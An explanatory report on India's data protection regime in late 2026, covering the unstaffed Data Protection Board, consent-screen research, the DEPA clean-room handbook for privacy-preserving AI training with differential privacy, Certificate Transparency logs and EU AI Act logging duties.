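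### A Data Protection Board without members

Registration opened in mid-November 2026. IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026) reports that the government launched an online portal for applications, which the Board will assess. The Act's main rights and duties, and the Board's powers to investigate and punish, take effect on 13 May 2027.

The Board had no members to carry out assessments. The government had advertised for a chairperson and four members in May, but a ministry official told Hindustan Times that it had not finalised the appointments as of 14 November (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026). No report of appointments had followed by early December. In the title of *DPDP Dilemma*, Verma (2026) asks whether the Board is ready for the consent managers.

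A few months' delay in registering companies would do little harm on its own, since most duties under the Act have not started. But the vacancy has already affected people with complaints. Chaudhary (2026) wrote in August in *India's Data Protection Board* that courts were referring litigants to a body "Established In Law, Absent In Fact". Once the Board's powers begin, it will have six months to finish each inquiry, with extensions of three months at a time, according to Storyboard18's *Cabinet Secretary to head Search panel for India’s new data protection board*. By May, new members will have to learn the job, register the first consent managers and prepare for complaints from a country of more than 1.4 billion people.

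The Board will investigate compliance, which software cannot do. When someone withdraws consent, the Act will require the company to stop using the data and erase it, unless another law requires keeping it. A consent manager can deliver the withdrawal and record the time, but checking whether the company deleted the data requires an investigator with legal powers. The RBI can already inspect lenders, but a patient whose insurer ignores a withdrawal will depend on the Board.

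### Whether people read what they approve

According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the Act requires consent to be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous. Software can make consent specific by fixing the dates and data types, and unambiguous by requiring a tap on a labelled button. For consent to be informed, the user must understand the request in the few seconds before tapping.

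Research on similar screens is discouraging. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) studied the lists of permissions that phones then showed users before they installed an app, which were short and standardised, much like an aggregator's screen. Only 17 per cent of participants paid attention to the lists, and 3 per cent of the 308 people surveyed online answered all three comprehension questions correctly. An Indian study, *Disclosures in Privacy Policies* (Bailey, Parsheera and colleagues, 2018), found that people struggled with ordinary terms such as "third party" and "affiliate". Someone sharing bank statements for a loan may take more care than someone installing a game, but may also be more hurried and less able to refuse.

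Repeated consent requests seem to make people less careful about accepting them. For *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell varied a consent box shown to 80,000 users of a privacy tool. Even these users, who had chosen to install privacy software, accepted more readily when the box looked more like a standard licence agreement, apparently because years of such agreements had taught them to click.

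This consent fatigue is a problem for the rule of one consent per purpose. A borrower may now see one request to assess a loan, another to monitor the account and a third in case payments fall behind. Each is clearer than the blanket consent that Tewari objected to, but a borrower who gets three requests is more likely to stop reading them. Sahamati's figures imply roughly eight to ten consents per customer since 2021, if the 40 to 50 million customers gave most of them. Consent managers could multiply that number by bringing in shops, hospitals and employers.

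The design of consent screens can help. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) tested the cookie notices that European websites use and found that removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The experiment had only 40 participants, but the effect was large, and it supports Sahamati's rule that every consent screen must show both "accept" and "reject". It also shows that a company could easily raise its fulfilment rate by removing the "reject" button, without persuading anybody to share their data.

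Telling people afterwards how their data was used may work better than asking for their consent beforehand. In *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!* (2015), Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues gave 23 Android users a tool for managing app permissions, then sent them messages showing how often apps had collected their data. The messages led 95 per cent to review their permissions and 58 per cent to restrict some of them further, even though they had already had the tool for a week. The sample is tiny, and the effect might fade as the messages become familiar. Still, a message such as "this app has read your bank account 45 times this month" tells people how an app has actually used their access, which a consent screen can't do because they see it before the app has any access.

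Aggregators have most of what they need to send customers messages about retrievals of their data. Every consent artefact must include an address to which a notification is sent each time the artefact is used, and customers can ask to see which institutions received their data. The messages would cover only retrievals, because the aggregator cannot see what a lender does with a file. They also would not help a borrower who needs the money and will approve whatever the lender asks. A limit that applies whether or not anyone reads the consent screen protects that borrower better, provided the companies retrieving the data are not the only ones who set it.

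## India's Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture for AI training

An Account Aggregator can limit which bank statements a lender receives, but no technical control applies once the lender has decrypted the file. India's Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) now includes designs meant to address this. In these designs, the data goes into a locked computing environment, the lender or AI developer sends in a program, and only the program's result comes out. On 30 October 2026, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) released a draft handbook for using this method to train AI models on records from hospitals, banks and public agencies.

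### From guidelines to a draft handbook

iSPIRT, a technology think tank whose volunteers design public digital systems, conceived DEPA in 2016. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published a discussion paper on it in August 2020 that warned consent alone "cannot be the only backstop to prevent data misuse". The Account Aggregators became DEPA's first working part a year later. iSPIRT's *DEPA is India’s structural response to AI’s prevailing political economy* presents the architecture as a way to give small developers the access to data that only large companies can now negotiate.

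MeitY set out a general AI policy in the India AI Governance Guidelines of 5 November 2025. The Press Information Bureau (2025) presented the guidelines as a framework for safe and inclusive use of AI across sectors. In January 2026, the government's Principal Scientific Adviser followed with a white paper, *Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework*.

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister responsible for MeitY, said on 8 October 2026 that legislation alone could not govern AI and that India needed "a techno-legal solution", according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). He promised a consultation paper within a month. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) describes the paper as the foundation of the new framework. Two weeks later he said AI's risks now warranted a law. EconoTimes' *India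 Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) notes that only months earlier the government had seen no need for a law covering every sector.

On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the paper's delay to developments in advanced AI models. India therefore has a fairly detailed technical design for one problem, privacy in AI training, before it has decided what its AI law should require.

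iSPIRT thinks India has little choice but to rely on technical enforcement. In iSPIRT's *FAQs and Facts on Techno-Legal Regulation*, its volunteers argue that a country of 1.4 billion people lacks the judges and auditors to police AI case by case, and that people who cannot afford lawyers will suffer first. The shortage is real, as the Data Protection Board's empty seats show. But a country short of auditors will also struggle to check whether the technical systems work as their designers describe.

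### One hospital's records

A hospital might have the records of 10,000 tuberculosis patients, and a start-up might want to use them to train a model that predicts which patients will stop responding to treatment. The hospital could remove the names and share a copy. The Handbook rejects that option because of "re-identification risks and utility loss", according to Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026). A record with an age, a postcode and three admission dates may match only one person in a town, and removing those details would make the data less useful. The hospital could also refuse to share the records, as often happens now, and the Handbook calls the result a "Data Deadlock".

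The Handbook's alternative has four parts: a data exchange platform, electronic contracts, a secure data environment and differential privacy. Under the process that iSPIRT describes, the hospital's records would go through them roughly like this:

1. The hospital removes names and ID numbers and lists the dataset on the data exchange platform, where the start-up finds it. A company known as a data collaborative may clean and catalogue the records and handle payment.
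2. The hospital and the start-up sign an electronic contract that software can read. It fixes the dataset, the permitted purpose, the privacy settings and the price.
3. The hospital encrypts the records. It gives the key to a key service, with instructions to release it only to an environment that is running the approved program under this contract.
4. The secure data environment, a trusted execution environment that iSPIRT calls a confidential clean room, sends an attestation. If everything matches, the service releases the key and the clean room decrypts the records.
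5. The program trains the start-up's model, adding the random noise that differential privacy requires.
6. The trained model and a log leave the clean room. Only the start-up can decrypt the model.

Ajay Kumar Sood, the Principal Scientific Adviser, said at the launch that the model travels to the data and not the reverse, according to Business Standard's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026). His description is slightly simplified. In iSPIRT's example of three drug companies studying a rare disease, each company uploads its encrypted trial data to a clean room, and iSPIRT's interactive demonstration requires an account with Microsoft's Azure cloud. An encrypted copy of a hospital's data may well leave the building, but the hospital decides which program can read it.

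This is a much stronger control than a consent artefact because the start-up never has the records, so it can't reuse them for another project or forget to delete them. The weak point is now step 3, where somebody has to approve the program. If that person misses a hidden instruction to copy patients' records into the model file, attestation will not catch it.

### What differential privacy guarantees

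Training a model in a secure environment does not protect the records if the model memorises them. As iSPIRT points out, researchers have extracted names, phone numbers and medical discussions from models trained on them. A simpler attack, called membership inference, tests whether a particular person's record was in the training data, often by checking whether the model is unusually confident about it. For the tuberculosis dataset, confirming that a person's record was included would reveal their diagnosis.

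Differential privacy limits how much the result of training can depend on any one person. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here Pr means probability and e is about 2.718. D could be the hospital's dataset and D′ the same dataset without one patient, or the other way round, since the bound holds in both directions. S could be all the models that would lead an insurer to conclude that this patient has tuberculosis. If the insurer would reach that conclusion 2 per cent of the time without the patient's record, the formula caps how often it could do so with the record.

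The table gives this cap for three values of ε, leaving out δ. The last column shows how sure an attacker could become about whether the patient is in the dataset, starting from even odds.

| ε | e^ε | Highest chance, if 2% without the record | Attacker's highest certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 3.3% | 62% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 5.4% | 73% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 40% | 95% |

These are worst cases, and real attacks usually achieve much less. The University of Washington's *Preserving the privacy of AI training data* cites official US guidance that an ε below 1 generally keeps the risk low, and notes that many real systems use values between 1 and 10. It also mentions experiments in which an ε as high as 3 gave meaningful protection against membership inference.

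The δ in the formula is a small allowance for cases where the multiplier fails. It has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of patients. A procedure that published the complete record of one patient, picked at random from the 10,000, would satisfy the definition with an ε of zero and a δ of one in 10,000. A δ of one in a million rules that procedure out.

Opacus, one of the software libraries that iSPIRT's *DEPA for Training* supports, provides this guarantee by a standard method. Training proceeds in small batches, say 200 patients at a time. For each patient, the software calculates how the record would change the model, and shrinks the change if it exceeds a fixed limit. It then adds up the 200 changes, along with random noise that might typically be about as large as the limit for one patient. A single unusual patient therefore moves the total by no more than the noise does.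 If 150 patients' records would all change the model in the same way, they can move the total 150 times as far, so the model still learns the pattern they share.

### Spending a privacy budget

Each training run reveals a little more about the same patients. Under simple composition, the simplest rule for totalling this privacy loss, the ε values of separate runs add together, and so do the δ values. The hospital can set a limit on the total, called a privacy budget, and the clean room blocks further runs once the start-up has used it up.

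With a total ε of 3, the start-up can train six times at 0.5 each. Each run can multiply the probability of a revealing outcome by at most 1.65, and all six together by at most about 20 (1.65^6, or e^3). A seventh run would raise the total to 3.5 and the maximum multiplier to about 33. Adding the ε values is a cautious method. More exact accounting for the type of noise used in training often gives a lower total, so the real system might allow more runs from the same budget.

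Six runs are few, since developers normally train a model dozens of times to compare settings. Each run on the real records uses up privacy budget, even if they discard the model. They can practise on public or synthetic data first. They could also use the whole budget on one run at an ε of 3, which needs less noise and should give a more accurate model, but leaves no budget for another run if they make a mistake.

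A privacy budget protects patients only if it covers every use of their data, and developers are likely to look for ways around it. If each new contract brought a fresh budget of 3, a developer could register two companies, train one model through each and compare them. The true total would be 6, which allows a multiplier of about 400. The same problem can arise without cheating when a patient has attended two participating hospitals. It also arises if a patient with five admissions has five rows in the table and the software protects each row instead of each person. An advertised ε of 0.5 is then 2.5 for that patient.

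In iSPIRT's design the contract sets the privacy terms, so the hospital and the start-up also choose the total ε. The start-up wants a high ε because that means less noise and a better model, and a hospital that earns money from each run has little reason to resist. A regulator could set a ceiling, as with the robustness thresholds for the EU AI Act. But even a low ε, such as 0.5, does not protect patients if someone breaks into the hospital's own database. NIST, the American standards agency, illustrates its draft guidance on differential privacy with a pyramid in which ε is the smallest block, at the top, and the exposure that comes from collecting the data at all is the largest, at the bottom.

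### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy hides individuals but lets the model learn about groups, which is the purpose of training it. An insurer that obtained the tuberculosis model could use it to refuse cover to people likely to relapse. These could include people who were never patients at the hospital, because the model predicts relapse from general patterns that also apply to people outside the training data.

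The contract can forbid this use, but technical controls no longer apply once the start-up has decrypted the model, just as they no longer apply once a lender has decrypted a bank statement. The hospital could extend those controls to the finished model by insisting that it stay in a clean room and answer only permitted questions. Somebody would still need to find out what the people asking the questions did with the answers.

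The guarantee also does not make the model fair. If the hospital misdiagnosed women more often than men, the model will learn from those misdiagnoses. iSPIRT suggests that a clean room could calculate the demographic make-up of each incoming dataset and compare it with a regulator's baseline. This check would detect a dataset with too few women, but it would not detect wrong diagnoses in a dataset with enough women.

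The noise can also introduce bias. If only 12 of the 10,000 patients have a rare drug-resistant strain, noise that hides one patient may also hide all 12, and the model will then predict badly for the people who most need a warning. Something similar can happen in federated learning, where hospitals keep their data and train a shared model together. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) warns of unexpected imbalances in accuracy and continuing privacy risks. A hospital could check for such imbalances by testing the model separately on each patient group, if the groups are large enough.

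### What is already running

DEPA Private Inferencing, one of the newer designs, is in use. It applies an existing model or program to a person's data instead of training a new one. In the first deployment, a financial technology company checks whether a customer already has an account at a certain bank. The company encrypts the customer's phone number and tax number and sends them to a clean room that holds the bank's customer list. The program checks them against the list, returns yes or no to the company and keeps nothing.

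Samyog, a not-for-profit set up for the purpose, approves the clean-room code and runs the key service, so neither the company nor the bank controls the keys. The service releases a key only after a successful attestation. iSPIRT reports more than 2 million queries in the first two weeks, with 99 per cent of answers arriving in under a tenth of a second. These figures come from the designers, who do not name the bank or the company, but they suggest that the method is fast enough for ordinary business.

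The customer benefits because the bank does not learn who uses the other company. But the company learns who has an account at the bank, and after asking about everybody it has a complete list. The clean room can't determine whether the company has a good reason to want that list. iSPIRT says the user's consent governs what goes into the clean room, so this part of the system has the same weakness as an aggregator's consent screen. iSPIRT also expects the method to spare the bank much of the work of managing consent under the new data protection law. No court or regulator can have tested that view, because the law's main duties have not taken effect yet.

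The training system is at a much earlier stage.

| Part of India's plan | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Account Aggregators | In wide use since 2021 |
| Private inferencing | Working between one bank and one company |
| AI training | Draft handbook and demonstration code |
| AI Chain, a shared record of how people use data and models | Proposal |
| General rules for AI | Consultation paper delayed |

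Abrar (2026) reports in *India's DEPA Framework* that pilots in finance and healthcare are planned. iSPIRT's published training code carries a notice that it "is work-in-progress and should not be used in production". The code includes demonstrations that predict COVID-19 infections with data from three providers, outline brain tumours on scans from four, and estimate credit risk from six datasets. These demonstrations show that the components work together, but they cannot show whether a real hospital's lawyers would sign the contract or whether the model would still be accurate enough for a doctor to use after noise is added.

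Some claims about the system go well beyond this. The Handbook puts the potential gain to India's economy at $500 billion by 2030, and an iSPIRT article on data sovereignty describes the infrastructure as "now in place". That description is roughly true for private inferencing but premature for training.

### Consent and the Canadian stroke registry

In the hospital example, nobody asked the patients for consent. Sundaram, Vaswani and colleagues proposed the training design in *Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) for Training Machine Learning (ML) Models* as an addition to privacy laws that stress specific consent. Yet two iSPIRT volunteers have written that clean rooms remove the need for consent to data sharing, because no outside party receives the raw data. According to iSPIRT's summary, critics of the Handbook say it overlooks the people the data describes and benefits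 only institutions and AI developers.

iSPIRT's main reply concerns a Canadian stroke registry that required hospitals to obtain each patient's consent. Participation collapsed. Among patients who consented, 6.9 per cent died in hospital, compared with 21.7 per cent of those who did not. If the two groups had been the same size, the true death rate would have been about 14 per cent, and researchers relying on the registry would have seen half of it. iSPIRT fears that a national tuberculosis or cancer model would leave out poor rural patients in the same way.

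The example suits emergency medicine. Someone who has just had a severe stroke may be unable to speak, so asking for consent removes the sickest patients almost automatically. The example is weaker for the Handbook's other intended uses. A bank, for instance, can ask its customers through an app, and most of them are able to answer. The figures are also evidence against only opt-in consent, which leaves out everyone who has not said yes. If the hospital told patients about the project and removed only those who objected, unconscious patients would stay in the dataset, and so would most people who never answer letters.

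iSPIRT argues further that consent is permission and not protection. A person who clicks "I agree" gets no technical safeguard from doing so, and can't meaningfully withdraw afterwards, because nobody knows how to remove one record's influence from a large model without costly retraining. Differential privacy limits that influence from the start, whether or not the person agreed. This is a strong argument for having the safeguard in every case. It is not an argument against asking as well, and if withdrawal is impossible after training, people have more reason to want a say before it.

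DEPA training also raises a legal difficulty, because India's data protection law covers data about identifiable people and requires consent unless an exception applies. The Handbook justifies the clean room and the noise on the ground that people can be re-identified from the records used for training. If that is right, the records that enter the clean room are probably still personal data, and the hospital needs a legal basis for using them. Supporters of DEPA training can respond that the records no longer identify anyone, but that would conflict with the Handbook's reason for the safeguards. iSPIRT accepts that institutions must obtain consent where the law requires it, so whether the hospital needs consent will depend on how the Data Protection Board and the courts read the exceptions.

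iSPIRT suggests that data collaboratives could bargain on behalf of many people and share the proceeds. Each person's share would be small. If the start-up paid a million rupees for the tuberculosis records, each patient would get 100 rupees, about a dollar, before the collaborative deducted its costs. iSPIRT also mentions priority access to treatment for the hospitals and communities that contribute data, which would probably be worth more to a patient than the money.

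### Clean rooms elsewhere

Critics also say none of this is new. Finland's Findata, which opened in 2019, and the secure data environments of Britain's National Health Service let researchers analyse records under controlled conditions. *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (2024) cites commercial clean rooms from Amazon and Snowflake.

iSPIRT replies that UPI did not invent the QR code either. It sees DEPA's contribution as a common set of contracts and technical rules that any hospital and any developer can use, where a national health service can simply run one secure environment for data it already holds. It cites a brain-tumour project led by Penn Medicine, an American hospital system, in which 71 institutions spent years negotiating agreements and connecting their computers.

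Patients and developers don't particularly need the architecture to be new, so the objection that it isn't matters only if existing systems would work as well. The Penn Medicine example supports iSPIRT's case because standard contracts would remove some of the delay. Some delay would remain because hospitals also disagree about price, who pays if a model harms someone, and whether a rival should benefit from their records. Software can't settle these disagreements because it only carries out terms the parties have already agreed on.

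The comparison with earlier systems also leaves out legal pressure, such as the Reserve Bank's rule that lenders using the aggregator network must share their own data. The draft handbook appears to have nothing as forceful, and it lists as a barrier that the drawbacks of sharing often outweigh the benefits. A clean room reduces the hospital's risk of a leak, but the plan relies on incentive models to make sharing beneficial, and these are still on its roadmap.

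### The zone of mischief

Rahul Matthan, a lawyer at the firm Trilegal, supports techno-legal regulation but worries that it will work too well. His *Zone of Mischief* points out that manufacturers could easily build cars that never exceed the speed limit, yet regulators do not require it. A driver who runs a red light on the way to hospital can expect a police officer to be lenient. Matthan uses the term "zone of mischief" for the gap between what the law permits and what a machine can do, and he thinks society needs it for innovation as well as for emergencies. People who exceed a limit sometimes show that better technology has made it outdated, and regulators can then revise it. Regulators would not get that evidence if nobody could break the rule.

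iSPIRT's FAQs respond to reservations that Matthan expressed in January 2025, mainly about whether technical records can establish who is liable for harm from AI. Part of the response bears on the zone of mischief too. Since nobody can list in advance all the ways in which AI may fail, iSPIRT proposes to begin with a basic set of coded rules and revise them as failures come to light. A later post, iSPIRT's *FAQs and Facts on Techno-Legal Regulation 2.0*, adds that regulators should require outcomes, such as privacy in AI training, and leave developers to choose the technology. Regular audits and reviews of the measurements would keep the rules up to date.

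This deals well with rules that are too weak, because a leak or a biased model is visible and prompts somebody to tighten them. Matthan worries about rules that are too strict, because the harm they do goes unnoticed. If the clean room refuses the seventh training run, nobody learns that the seventh model would have spotted drug resistance a month earlier. Requiring an outcome only partly helps, since someone has to turn "privacy" into a number, such as 3, before a machine can enforce it.

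Privacy budgets are nevertheless a poor place to allow rule-breaking. A driver can speed down an empty road without lasting harm, but a hospital can't recover the privacy it gives up in an extra training run. The hospital could get most of the benefit Matthan wants by allowing a logged override or by testing looser settings on synthetic patient data. Other terms of an electronic contract, such as a ban on combining two datasets, are easier to relax for a trial, so a designer who wants evidence about old limits could start with those.

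### iSPIRT's part in the policy

iSPIRT, the organisation that answers these objections, also helped write the policy. Its co-founder Sharad Sharma sat on the committee that developed the AI Governance Guidelines, according to Construction World's *India Unveils National AI Governance Guidelines*. iSPIRT then helped MeitY prepare the Handbook, and Sharma spoke at the launch. Shyam Sundaram and Kapil Vaswani, who proposed the training design in their book chapter, are iSPIRT volunteers and helped write its announcement of the software.

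There is a good case for this. Few people understand confidential computing, differential privacy and Indian public systems well enough to design a system that combines them, and a ministry that excluded them would probably buy a design from a cloud company with more to gain. iSPIRT publishes its code, so outsiders can look for faults, and the Handbook is a draft open to criticism. Balaraman Ravindran, a university professor, chaired the guidelines committee, whose members came from government, academia and industry. Matthan was one of them, so the policy's drafters included someone who had thought carefully about the dangers of rigid code.

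Nothing suggests that iSPIRT distorted the policy for money. But people who have worked on a design for years are likely to see its merits more clearly than those of a simpler alternative, such as a secure research centre run by the health ministry. Financial interests will come later, since iSPIRT expects most data collaboratives to be for-profit businesses that charge developers, which will give them a reason to favour more training and larger budgets.

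iSPIRT could build the planned pilots while a university or the government's auditors evaluate them independently. The evaluators could measure how much the noise reduces accuracy for each group of patients, how long the parties take to agree on contracts, and whether an ordinary secure server would work as well.

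## Tamper-evident logs: website certificates and AI records

A hospital that lets a start-up train a model in a clean room gets a log of the run, but the log is little use if somebody can secretly edit it afterwards. Web browsers have dealt with the same problem on a very large scale by relying on Certificate Transparency, a set of public append-only logs of the certificates used to verify websites' identities. iSPIRT cites these logs as a precedent for recording what AI systems do.

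### Why browsers needed a public record

When a customer opens a bank's website, the browser must check that the computer at the other end belongs to the bank. The site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular web address. An organisation called a certificate authority signs it after checking that the applicant controls the address. Browsers and operating systems carry lists of the authorities they trust, and an authority on the list can normally issue a certificate for any address. One careless or hacked authority therefore endangers every website, including those that get their certificates elsewhere.

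In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and somebody used a false certificate for google.com to intercept the traffic of users in Iran. According to *Certificate Transparency*, by the Google engineer Ben Laurie, DigiNotar had known about the breach for more than a month. It had issued at least 531 fraudulent certificates, and nobody may ever know the full number because its records were incomplete. It went bankrupt that September. Google had no list where it could look up who was issuing certificates in its name.

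Certificate Transparency was the response to that attack, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). It works like this:

1. An authority sends each new certificate to several public logs, which independent organisations run.
2. Each log replies with a signed timestamp.
3. The website presents the certificate together with the timestamps.
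4. The browser rejects the certificate unless it comes with timestamps from at least two logs.
5. The website's owner, or a monitoring service, searches the logs for certificates that the owner did not order.

The original standard is *Certificate Transparency*, from the IETF, the engineers' body that sets internet standards. It states that logs let the people named in a false certificate find out about it, but do not stop an authority from issuing one.

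The timestamp in the second step is only a promise to publish the certificate soon, because authorities did not want to wait for publication before issuing it. Google engineer Adam Langley pointed out on his blog, ImperialViolet (2012), that this moves the problem from authorities that fail to publish certificates to logs that fail to publish them as promised. Requiring several logs helps, but outsiders also need a way to check each log, which a Merkle tree provides.

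### How a Merkle tree exposes an edited log

Suppose a log holds eight certificates, A to H. The log hashes each certificate, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating until one hash is left.

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | ABCDEFGH |
| Third | ABCD, EFGH |
| Second | AB, CD, EF, GH |
| First | A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H |

The log's operator signs and publishes the last hash, called the root. With SHA-256, the root is 32 bytes long no matter how many certificates the log holds. Changing one character in certificate C changes its hash, and therefore also changes CD, ABCD and the root.

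An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the log. For certificate C, the log supplies three hashes, D, AB and EFGH. A browser that has C hashes it, then combines the result with D to get CD, CD with AB to get ABCD, and ABCD with EFGH. If the final result equals the signed root, C is in the log. If C were not in the log, nobody could make up three hashes that lead to the signed root, for the same reason that nobody can construct two files with the same hash.

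Each hash in the proof covers half of the remaining tree, so a log with n entries needs about log₂ n hashes. A log of 2³⁰ entries, or about 1.07 billion, needs 30. Each hash is 32 bytes, so the proof takes 960 bytes, whereas a list of every entry's hash would take about 34 gigabytes. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only added entries since an earlier date. The example log's root combined ABCD with EF when the log held six certificates, and combines ABCD with EFGH now that it holds eight. To prove consistency, the log supplies the hashes ABCD, EF and GH. A monitor that saved the old root checks that the first two hashes produce it, then uses all three to reproduce the new root. ABCD and EF appear in both calculations, so the first six certificates have not changed. If the log had altered B, it could not supply hashes that produce both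 roots. For a log of 2³⁰ entries, a consistency proof needs at most 31 hashes.

A dishonest log operator could still evade these proofs by keeping two trees, showing a victim's browser the one that includes a false certificate and the website's owner the one without it. Each tree would pass every test on its own. To detect the deception, the browser and the owner would have to compare the signed roots they received. Two roots that no consistency proof can connect would be conclusive evidence against the operator. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (IETF, 2021) explains that anyone who has seen a signed timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof, and that an operator who can't supply one has broken the promise to include the certificate in the log.

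### Who enforces the rule

Browser makers enforce Certificate Transparency. iSPIRT notes that Chrome and Apple have required logging for certificates issued after 2018. An authority that skips the logs can still sign certificates, but most visitors to its customers' websites would see a warning, so it would soon lose its customers. Browser makers can also drop an authority from their lists of trusted authorities.

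In September 2015, Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, issued a certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Google found it in the logs within three days, and Symantec revoked it at once. Symantec said its staff had been running tests, and it at first counted 23 such certificates. Google found more in the logs within minutes, and the count eventually passed 2,600. Chrome's developers then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued. After further problems emerged in 2017, they stopped trusting its existing certificates in stages, finishing in October 2018.

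After the Symantec case, Chrome and Mozilla decided to stop trusting certificates that another authority, Entrust, issued after November 2024, because of concerns about its compliance, according to Cloudflare. Entrust arranged to supply its customers with certificates through a partner.

NPCI, by contrast, has never enforced its cap against PhonePe. The app's users would quickly notice if it did. Browser makers have an easier job because a website can replace its certificate without its visitors noticing, and Symantec's customers had about a year to do so.

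The arrangement gives a few companies a great deal of power. Google makes the leading browser, runs its own logs and was the victim in both the DigiNotar and Symantec cases. If Chrome stops trusting a certificate authority, the authority cannot appeal to a regulator. The logs offer some protection against abuse because anyone can read the disputed certificates and judge whether the accusation is fair.

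### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service at 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up the numerical addresses of websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without asking Cloudflare. Someone who held one of them and could intercept a device's traffic might have posed as Cloudflare and seen or redirected the device's lookups.

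All twelve certificates were in the public logs, but more than 18 months passed before anyone reported a problem. A post about them appeared on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare's staff misjudged two reports sent through its vulnerability programme. On 3 September, they acted on Zhang's (2025) *Incident Report*, which was sent to a public mailing list. Microsoft moved to block the certificates that evening, and Fina revoked the last of them the next morning.

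Cloudflare runs logs itself, as well as a monitor that warns its customers about suspicious certificates, but it admits to three failures of its own: the monitor did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses, the company had not filtered the alerts well enough for its staff to keep up, and it had not turned alerts on for all its domains because so many were irrelevant.

The harm was probably small. Fina said that it had issued the certificates as internal tests and destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Chrome, Apple, Android and Mozilla did not trust Fina by default, though Microsoft did, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. The certificates were discovered partly by luck, because most programs that look up addresses don't require timestamps. Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs, and they would have worked just as well in any of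 those programs that trusted Fina.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act makes logging a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. Three of its articles divide the work.

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, which develops the system | Build it to record events automatically throughout its life, including those that help to identify risks and substantial modifications |
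| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer, which uses the system | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Article 12 is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. For other systems, the provider has to work out which events matter.

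None of these articles requires an append-only log or obliges a company to give an outsider a copy of a root, so an ordinary file that an administrator can edit may be enough. The draft European standard on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has a clause on log protection that could require more.

The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the law postpones them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028.

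Missing standards were one reason for the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had by then published only one of the standards, on quality management. The logging rules depend on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which describes how AI systems should log events in general, and a European draft that relates it to the Act. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was out for comment.

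In January 2026, iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* listed 14 June 2027 as the planned date for European publication of the international standard. If that date holds, companies will have less than six months to adopt the standard before the December deadline. They can comply without a standard, but companies that follow one published in the EU's Official Journal are legally presumed to have complied.

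Companies already sell software for these duties. *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes a product that records an AI agent's steps, hashes them and sorts the results into evidence for Articles 12, 19 and 26. The hashes would expose tampering by an outsider. But a provider that edits its own records can hide the change by computing new hashes, unless a regulator or customer already holds the old ones.

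### AI Chain and the argument over liability

iSPIRT has proposed a far more ambitious record called AI Chain, as a companion to India's DEPA designs for AI training. AI Chain would follow data and models from one company to the next, through training, release and use. Each action would produce a signed receipt. If the start-up with the tuberculosis model sold it to a clinic, the receipt for one prediction might look like this:

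| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| User | A code for the doctor that has no meaning outside this service |
| Model and data | Model version 4, trained on dataset version 2 |
| Operation | Generate a prediction |
| Time | 3 March, 9.14 a.m. |
| Operator | The company running the model |

The receipt would leave out the patient's details and the prediction itself. A distributed ledger, a database that several organisations hold copies of, would store the receipts, and a Merkle tree would secure them. Under iSPIRT's *DEPA AI Chain*, an industry self-regulatory body would carry out light audits.

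A government report of January 2025 had already suggested using technology to trace liability for AI. According to Mondaq's summary, *Report on AI governance guidelines*, it proposed using consent artefacts to give everyone in the industry an unalterable identity, then tracking what each of them did. Rahul Matthan, the lawyer who supports techno-legal regulation but worries about its rigidity, objected within days. He wrote in *The Report on AI Regulation* (2025) that the idea "makes my skin crawl" because it would turn a privacy tool into one for tracking people. He added that it would not work because consent managers cannot establish permanent identities or see the data they pass on.

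A month earlier, Matthan's *AI Liability* had raised a deeper problem, which is that AI systems are probabilistic but the law tends to give yes-or-no answers about liability. A model that is right 95 times in 100 will be wrong about some patients even if everyone involved did their job properly, and a perfect record of its predictions does not show whether a particular mistake was someone's fault.

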